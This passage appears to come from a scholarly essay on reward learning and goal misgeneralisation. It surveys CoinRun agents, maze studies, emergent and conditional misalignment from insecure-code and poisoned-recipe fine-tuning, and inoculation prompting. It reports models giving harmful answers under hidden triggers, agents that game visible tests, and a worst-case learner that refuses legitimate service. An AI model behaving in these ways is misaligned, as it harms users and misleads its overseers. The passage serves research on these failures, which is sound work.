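Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the rule to other kinds of evidence and tasks. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much harm the choice could do. Their learner can use people's comparisons between courses of action as well as demonstrations, and each piece of evidence removes the rewards that conflict with it. As long as the true reward is in the set, the learner's true loss can't exceed the largest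 loss over the set, which Lazzati and Metelli also compute. If that loss is too big, the learner must either collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Their algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another by a person's own standards. It finds the largest and smallest answers the feasible set allows, M and m, and reports the midpoint, so its error is at most (M − m)/2. They prove that when the learner has to estimate people's policies from samples, a manageable number of samples keeps the error within this bound plus a small chosen margin, with high probability. The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. It also assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the evidence with room to spare.

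In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice drives along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. One demonstration and five comparisons leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82. A learner that picked arbitrarily among the rewards that fit this evidence could have been wrong by 1.64. The midpoint is only 0.19 below the true answer of 0.39, but the range includes both positive and negative values, so the evidence doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

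### Learning enough to deal with someone

A learner may need to know about someone's reward only to deal with that person. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, as poachers respond to a ranger's patrols. They count an estimate of the follower's reward as good enough if the policy the leader would choose based on it is nearly the best one against the real follower. They use the term *strategic identifiability* for the question of whether behaviour contains enough information to find such an estimate.

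A market inspector faces the same problem with a shopkeeper who is tempted to give short weight. The shopkeeper knows how often the inspector comes but not on which days. He may dislike cheating, in which case short weight is worth 1 point less to him than full weight, whether or not anyone is watching. Or he may fear only detection, so that short weight is worth 2 points more than full weight on an unwatched day and 4 points less on a watched one. If he is noisily rational, with the noise parameter λ equal to 1, he gives short weight this often:

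| Shopkeeper | Inspector comes every second day | Inspector comes one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes cheating | 27% | 27% |
| Fears detection | 27% | 80% |

While the inspector comes every second day, both shopkeepers lose an average of 1 point from cheating, so he can't tell them apart however many times he visits. This doesn't matter if he plans to keep that schedule. If he wants to save time by coming less often, he needs to know which one he is dealing with, and he can find out by trying another schedule for a while.

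Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who has only watched the follower respond to one policy can't guarantee a regret below a certain fixed size with a probability above one half, however much data the leader has. They propose that the leader choose each new policy for what the follower's response will reveal. The leader's regret after K rounds is then roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They also show that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

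The guarantee covers games in which each side chooses once per round from a finite list of actions. The follower must be noisily rational, with a known amount of noise, and its reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The leader needs a warm-up period, whose length in the theorem grows exponentially as the follower's choices become less noisy. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat five alternatives, some of which had the advantage of observing players already in equilibrium. The simulated poachers behaved as the theory assumes, but a real shopkeeper who suspected that the new schedule was a trial might give full weight only until it ended.

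### Training where the agent does worst

A designer who can score an agent's conduct directly can apply worst-case reasoning to situations instead of rewards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for agents that learn by trial and error, without demonstrations. They want to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that was consistent with its training.

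In one example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 point and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner will average at most 0.001 points less than the best possible score. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so it may well produce this one, although the mouse will fail badly in mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

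In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse currently has the greatest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Because the mouse can see which maze it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of the best policy's return on average, whatever mixture of these mazes it meets later.

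This guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mazes, though it weakens only gradually if the adversary is imperfect. It also assumes that the agent will later meet only mazes it could have trained in, and that the reward was correct in all of them. The designers must therefore already know what they want in the rare situations where the goals lead to different actions. A learner that has only watched a shopkeeper in a busy market does not have this knowledge.

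Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of computer-generated mazes. In some, called distinguishing mazes, the two goals require different actions. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. The baseline was domain randomisation, the standard method of training on a fixed mixture. The last column shows roughly what share of the training mazes had to be distinguishing before the baseline learned the intended goal.

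| Mazes | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share the baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this baseline with two methods that use an adversary. One stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes to produce similar ones. Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible score in each maze. They tried both a practical estimate, which was the agent's best score so far in that maze, and an exact calculation, which depends on knowing how these particular mazes work.

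With the cheese in the corner, every version of the adversary led the agent to learn the intended goal when 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact calculation succeeded in all three environments at every non-zero share tested. The other versions failed when distinguishing mazes became rare enough, because an adversary can't select mazes it has never encountered. When the share was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create distinguishing mazes.

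The worst failure was in the keys and chests mazes. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent rarely did well in those by chance. The practical estimate of the best possible score was therefore too low, which made the agent's regret look small. As a result, the adversary could not identify the mazes in which the agent was doing badly, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

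When this training works, it makes conformity depend less on luck, because the adversary looks for situations in which the agent would act wrongly. The training doesn't show what the agent is pursuing, since any principle that recommends the right act in every maze would pass. As with the state's fines, the assurance covers only situations the adversary can reach.

### When the list is too long or too short

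Worst-case choice can become useless if the feasible set is too wide. Suppose the apprentice adds the possibility that his master would rather not serve strangers. He can't rule this out, because no stranger has come in before. Under this reward, turning the traveller away scores 10 and each way of selling him sugar scores 0, so every kind of sale now has a largest regret of 10. If turning him away scores 5 under honesty and 3 under money, its largest regret is 7. The cautious apprentice will therefore refuse to serve the traveller, although a master who wanted either honesty or money would prefer him to sell the finest sugar. If the set also includes the mirror image of every reward, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum, as in the theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to demonstrators of unknown rationality.

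Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, criticise worst-case choice because it can be too conservative and is often hard to compute. They also note that if rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy. Researchers avoid this by limiting rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, but it is unclear how the choice of range biases the result.

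Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over the feasible set instead. They show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes the demonstrator more likely to follow some policies than others, so they choose weights that favour no policy in advance. They prove that the learner can then get the policy with the lowest average regret by planning with a single average reward, for which they give a formula. This is much easier to compute. But it is odd to assume beforehand that a shopkeeper is as likely to set prices by the customer's hat as to charge everyone fairly. Averaging also gives up the protection against the worst case.

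The feasible set may also omit the true principle, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the master charges people what they can afford, a possibility the apprentice has never considered, and the traveller is poor. Offering him a discount would score 10 by the master's standard, and steering him towards the finest sugar might score 1. The apprentice falls 9 points short, although he had calculated that he could lose at most 3. He could not have foreseen this from his calculation, because it covers only the rewards on his list. Adding the missing reward would help with poor travellers, but a longer list also makes him more likely to turn customers away to satisfy wishes his master doesn't have.

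## Which goal trained agents adopt when several fit

A cautious apprentice can list the goals his master might have and reason about all of them, but an agent that learns by trial and error usually has no such list. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour until that behaviour earns a high reward. If several goals fit the behaviour, the agent will follow one of them, or a mixture, in new situations, even though nobody chose which.

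Someone persuaded by the sceptical theorems will expect the agent's goal to be arbitrary with respect to the designer's intention, because nothing in the training favours the intended goal over others that fit. Others expect regularities that can be discovered, because every training method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some solutions over others that fit equally well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, expect such biases usually to make one goal much more likely than the rest. Both views could be right, since a training method might consistently produce a goal the designer did not intend.

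### The coin experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't just memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

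Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had both fitted its training, which included no levels with the coin elsewhere to distinguish the two goals. When just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin elsewhere, agents became much more likely to pursue it.

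An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the raw score can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and were not discernibly affected by whether a coin was present. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different unintended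 goals.

### Training on reward and learning from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner that settles on the wrong reward has a false belief about the demonstrator, but the CoinRun agent had no beliefs about its designers. It never saw a demonstration and learned instead from rewards, which were correct in every level. Training gave it a goal in Shah and colleagues' modest sense that its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. The researchers were more like a learner watching a demonstrator, because they had to work out from the agent's behaviour whether it was trying to reach the coin, reach the wall or move right.

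The argument about missing situations also applies to demonstrations. Recordings of an expert who always found the coin on the right would fit both goals equally well. Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They showed it ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks the user for each unknown value and then answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" before answering. Because every example contained unknowns, the examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question".

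An agent can also learn to copy a demonstrator instead of adopting the demonstrator's goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

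The failure rates for agents trained on reward don't carry over to agents that learn from demonstrations, and the remedy is different. Designers who train on reward can move the coin and use the reward to correct the agent, provided it sometimes reaches the coin by chance. When an agent learns from demonstrations, someone has to show it the right act in the new situation. The agent then doesn't have to find that act by chance, but it does have to allow for the demonstrator's mistakes.

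### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in general terms in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs its developers can't check, but its definitions apply to any training. Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ some other objective.

- Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies in every training environment.
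- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in some possible environment, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
- An agent *goal misgeneralises* if it is optimal for U in training, but in new environments is optimal for some Ũ and does very badly by U.

The last definition distinguishes agents that pursue the wrong goal from agents that are incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this difference in their minimax regret experiments by also scoring agents on the unintended goal.

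Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training, and the training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. Then the method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralises. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere.
2. By ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so it is one of the agents the method may produce.
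3. By divergence, there is an environment outside training where it does very badly by U.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the coin is always at the right-hand end. Walking right is the only optimal policy for both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". If someone moves the coin to the left-hand end, an agent with the second goal walks away from it and gets no reward.

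The lemma shows that a bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. Its main assumption is that the training method may produce *any* agent that does well in training. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Developers who understood their method's inductive bias might be able to rule one out, so the lemma is compatible with the regularities that others hope to find.

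An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training experience distinguishes that goal from the intended one, a case the definition of ambiguity excludes. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster hits it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its experience did distinguish the two goals. But an agent that overvalued shields lost so few points in 25 steps that training did not correct the error. Agents trained in 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

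Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the answers fit both "say what is correct" and "say what the engineer will conclude". The two goals lead to different answers when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second goal resembles the shopkeeper's maxim of detection, since it depends on what an inspector would find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the agent gets more reward by reproducing them, and honesty no longer fits the training.

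### How much depends on chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests a bias towards colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Agents in the same experiment differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial settings and the mazes it trains on.

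With the red line and yellow gem, most agents again preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The reason seems to be that the agents receive images as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green grid, and a green line doesn't show up in the red grid. Agents choosing between a red line and a green line split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

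So the seed partly determined which goal an agent acquired. This supports the sceptics, because a designer who wanted an agent to find yellow lines wouldn't care which grid it used. It is also a practical example of Goodman's riddle, since "yellow" and "bright in the green grid" both described every goal the agent had seen, but a person would think only of the first.

The explanation is incomplete, since agents' choices between the red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. There were also rare exceptions, such as the one agent, out of 512 trained to find a white line, that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained 20 agents would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a result that occurs once in 500 agents.

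### Predicting the goal from the training

The best evidence for regularities comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, in a maze. Some agents trained on a single object, and others trained on one and then on a second. This gave 108 agents with different training histories, and Brown and Young later added 190 whose training also involved distractor objects. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 combinations of colour and shape made 276 pairs of objects, and each agent was tested 100 times on each pair.

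The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score each object for each agent, as chess federations rate players. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Their method for predicting these preferences from an agent's training history is called *latent policy gradients*. Instead of the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers, it tracks ten, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

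v = φ · Sw

where φ records the object's colour and shape, w contains the ten numbers, and S is a table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how features affect one another. The probability of reaching object a when b is also present is

P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1)

This is the noisily rational model, with a value of 0 for reaching neither. The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w to make the modelled agent more likely to reach its goal, and stops before the agent is perfectly reliable. A second stage of training starts from the values of w at the end of the first.

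Suppose, in a simplified version, that every feature starts at 0 and gains value equally fast, and that training continues until the goal object is worth 2. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 1. If the next stage trains on a red cross, the cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, half to red and half to cross.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
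|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Brown and Young found the same patterns in real agents. Values from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and kept the new one from gaining much value, so the order of training mattered. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Of all the features, crosses mattered most and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

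The full method uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.03 per cent on a measure that ignores attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Guessing would be right half the time. These figures come from the agents used to fit the method, but its average error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting (0.153, compared with 0.151 for those included and 0.368 for random guessing). A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Considering only the last stage reduced accuracy from 87.71 to 77.28 per cent, so earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages reduced it only to 87.10 per cent.

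These are strong results for such a simple model, but they come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one game. The preference for shape also differs from the preference for colour in the earlier mazes, so neither holds for trained agents in general. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, arguing that so many related training histories serve a similar purpose to repeating each one. That is reasonable for the average patterns, but it doesn't show how much an agent would change if retrained with another seed, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found can matter a great deal.

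### What this means for the five views

The sceptics are right that good performance in training doesn't select the intended goal, but the result is still predictable. It follows regularities that have little to do with what the designer wants. A designer who wants an agent to pursue red things, and trains it on red crosses, will probably get one that pursues crosses. Someone who knew Brown and Young's results would use red diamonds instead. The agents' consistent preferences also give some support to the assumption of noisy rationality, at least for agents like these, but they can't rule out the degenerate explanations, which fit any behaviour.

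The findings fit best with the view that a learner must already have a standard of relevance. The table S is in effect a measurement of such a standard, and the persistence of early values loosely resembles the upbringing Herman describes. But the network's standard may differ from ours, and designers who want the two to match have to shape it through the order and content of training.

The CoinRun results also support varied training, since varying 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. Variation was less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Designers also have to guess which constant features to vary, and few would have thought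 to include a pandemic. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before COVID-19, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It acquires the goal of booking restaurants and keeps pursuing it during the pandemic, even if it knows that she would now prefer video calls.

O'Neill's view is the hardest to apply. She holds that the principle on which an agent acts determines which description is right, but the CoinRun agent's behaviour suggested that its goal was to move right, while its critic's estimates suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. This case is no objection to her claim, which is about people, who can usually reflect on their maxims. But it suggests that a trained agent may have no single principle to recover.

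Regularities in which goal agents adopt may be a problem for those who think an exact answer is unnecessary. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This would work well for the agents that split between red and green lines, but it would have failed in CoinRun, where agents with different seeds consistently went right, because models that share a bias will agree on the same mistake.

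A further experiment could separate these views by combining the two maze studies and using demonstrations instead of rewards. Some agents would first learn a task in which colour matters, some would learn one in which shape matters, and some would have no earlier training. Researchers would then train all of them to copy a demonstrator that always walks to red things, in mazes where all or nearly all red things are crosses. The red object would have another shape in 0, 1 or 10 per cent of demonstrations. With 50 seeds for each combination, researchers would need to train 450 agents, which would take about 300 hours on one graphics processor if each agent took the 40 minutes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed.

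If agents trained earlier on colour reliably pursued red things, even when no demonstrations distinguished between the possible goals, that would support the standard of relevance. If the effect of earlier training disappeared once 1 per cent of demonstrations distinguished between the goals, varied demonstrations would matter more. If the agents' goals varied widely between seeds, whatever their earlier training, that would support the sceptics. The researchers could also let the agents stop and ask when copies with different seeds disagreed, and count how many mistakes this prevented. They would need agents that understand language to test whether it helps for the demonstrator to explain its purpose.

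## Whether stating the purpose changes what a model learns

Nobody could explain to the game-playing agents why the coin mattered, because the agents didn't understand language. With a language model, researchers can state the purpose of the demonstrations and test whether that changes what the model learns from them.

Suppose an apprentice thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his master is a cheat, and then sees him charge a child twice the fair price for sugar. If a cheat would do this half the time, and an honest man would do it by mistake once in a thousand sales, the sale raises that probability to about 83 per cent. But if the apprentice knows that the child's mother asked his master to show her son how traders cheat, the same sale leaves the probability at 1 per cent, because an honest man would be as willing to do that as a cheat.

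Experiments on language models can copy this arrangement by keeping the demonstrated answers the same and changing only the description of the situation. A consistent difference in what the models learn must then come from the description. Del Pinal and colleagues' study of ethical outlooks couldn't isolate this effect, because both the refusals and the reasons differed between outlooks.

### Insecure code for a class

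Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that request. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for a flaw and the answer didn't mention it. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others emergent misalignment.

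*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an earlier comparison by Betley and colleagues. In one set of training examples, ordinary requests were answered with insecure code. A second set had exactly the same answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. In a control set, ordinary requests were answered with secure code. Only the first set produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the class request made it possible to explain the insecure answers without assuming malice.

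The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A coherent answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

Dubiński and colleagues reworded these questions to resemble the class requests. The user now said he was preparing materials for a class, that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, and that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the class requests had given almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with the new wording they gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. One answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. For GPT-4o the rate was 0.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near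 zero with either wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

The new wording contains no harmful request. A model that had learned to supply flawed work when a teacher requests it should have answered normally, because this teacher had ruled out deliberate errors.

The class request had still prevented most of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues then put class-style questions to GPT-4.1 models trained with and without the class request. They also trained some models on code that GPT-4.1 had written, and repeated the comparison with models trained on bad computer security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

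| Answers used in training | Unrequested | Requested for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code written by Claude | 64.1 | 8.0 |
| Insecure code written by GPT-4.1 | 44.5 | 0 |
| Bad security advice written by Qwen3-32B | 67.8 | 11.6 |
| Bad security advice written by GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 0 |

On the plain questions, the class request reduced misaligned answers from 57.7 to 0.2 per cent for Claude's code, and from 56.3 per cent to zero for Qwen's advice. On class-style questions, some misalignment remained, but only about an eighth as much for Claude's code and a sixth as much for Qwen's advice. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the class request eliminated the misalignment. Repeating the experiment with code collected slightly differently gave the same pattern, although unrequested code caused less misalignment.

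### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently found a way to use this effect deliberately, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. They added to the training requests an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction when they used the model.

In the simplest example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them in unrelated conversations. When the training requests included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering. The instruction separated the two habits without any new answers. Varied demonstrations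 could also have separated them, but somebody would have had to write answers with only one of the habits.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating at set tasks, and on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced some broad misalignment, and training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in each case. The models kept the narrow habit, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it without the instruction.

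The content of the instruction matters. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often has a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a maths problem and the answer praises the user and confirms the solution. The user was always right, so the examples fitted both "confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user says". The trained model tended to agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this tendency. That instruction states when agreeing is right, which the examples alone did not make clear.

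But small changes in wording could spoil the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. A person who understood the purpose of the examples would hardly notice the change.

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on programming answers that cheated by working only for the one test the model could see. Training it with instructions that asked for such code reduced how much it learned to cheat. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. They think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating answers.

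Both groups' explanations start from what the model would do before training. If the instruction already makes the answer likely, Tan and colleagues suggest, the answer is less surprising and training has less to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the original model's probability of giving answer y to request x in context C. Adding the instruction changes the context from C₀ to Cₛ, and the score

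A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

measures how much more likely the instruction makes the answer. Suppose the model writes insecure code with probability 0.001 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. To make insecure code almost certain, training has to raise the natural logarithm of its probability by about 6.9 without the instruction, but by only 0.7 with it. The difference of 6.2 is A. The apprentice reasons in a similar way when he learns of the mother's request, which already accounts for the inflated price and leaves little to blame on his master's character.

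Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by creating new associations. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to write in capitals when it was called Alice in its instructions and in Spanish when it was called Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Calling it Bob during this training was about as effective as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so the name worked because the model had learned to associate it with Spanish. Calling it Alice had a weaker effect on capitals.

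Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training with how well it prevented the model from learning it. In four cases the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. The instructions might have raised the probability of cheating from, say, one in a million to one in ten thousand, which would count in the formula but rarely show up in a test. If they had no such effect, the explanation is incomplete.

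### Poison in the fish recipes

A model can also learn unstated limits if the examples contain them. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. Harmful dishes made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes. They then asked the models the eight questions in their ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

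When GPT-4o was trained on data that was 20 per cent harmful recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The rate was 8.7 per cent when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 per cent when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4 per cent when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10 per cent harmful recipes.

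GPT-4o's behaviour looks like a maxim with a restricted circumstance, roughly "when fish or the sea comes up, do harm". The safe recipes had shown that pork dishes fell outside the circumstance, but no example showed whether fishing trips did. The model extended the circumstance from fish dishes to the sea, and the act from adding poison to giving other harmful answers. The comparison covers only the circumstance and the act, because nothing in the results shows that the model was pursuing an end.

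A few thousand examples taught the model a restriction almost as odd as those in the maxims about herons and strawberries. An observer who relies on what people usually care about would ask the ordinary questions, find nothing wrong, and have no reason to ask about fishing.

Insecure code had the same effect when Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with harmless conversations. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. They trained another model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. It also passed the ordinary test, but gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time in the Python format, which is low but ten times the rate without the format.

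### The model's own answers and reasoning

If stating a purpose works by making the answers less surprising, it should work best on answers that the model would have given for that purpose anyway. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by instructing GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to respond truthfully and helpfully to everything else. Each model wrote false answers to the same 6,000 questions. The researchers then trained each model either on its own answers or on the other's, always with the instruction. They kept only answers without any word beginning with "a", since a model has almost nothing to learn from its own unfiltered output.

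With the original instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 21.6 per cent of the time after training on Qwen's lies, and 11.6 per cent after training on its own lies. The instruction required truthful and helpful answers to these questions because they aren't trivia, so the model had learned to misbehave even when instructed not to.

Models differed in how much they benefited from training on their own answers. When a longer instruction presented the lies as a game, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time after training on Qwen's lies and 2.1 per cent after training on its own. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell only from 16.1 to 15.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues then collected lies from five models and ranked them by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers rose from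 0.2 per cent with the most probable lies to 8.7 per cent with the second least probable, and Qwen's rose from 2.7 to 15.8 per cent. So Qwen also benefited when the lies were probable enough, which fits the idea that how surprising the answers are matters more than who wrote them.

Written reasoning can make an answer less surprising by giving a reason for it, for instance that the user wants an incorrect answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on lies from Qwen, with or without the reasoning Qwen had written before each one. Including the reasoning reduced misaligned answers under the original instruction from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. This is a fairer comparison than the one they also make with the earlier 18.4 per cent, because that model had trained on much shorter lies. When they swapped the models' roles, reasoning didn't help. Qwen gave misaligned answers 17.0 per cent of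 the time, about as often as it had without reasoning in the earlier experiment.

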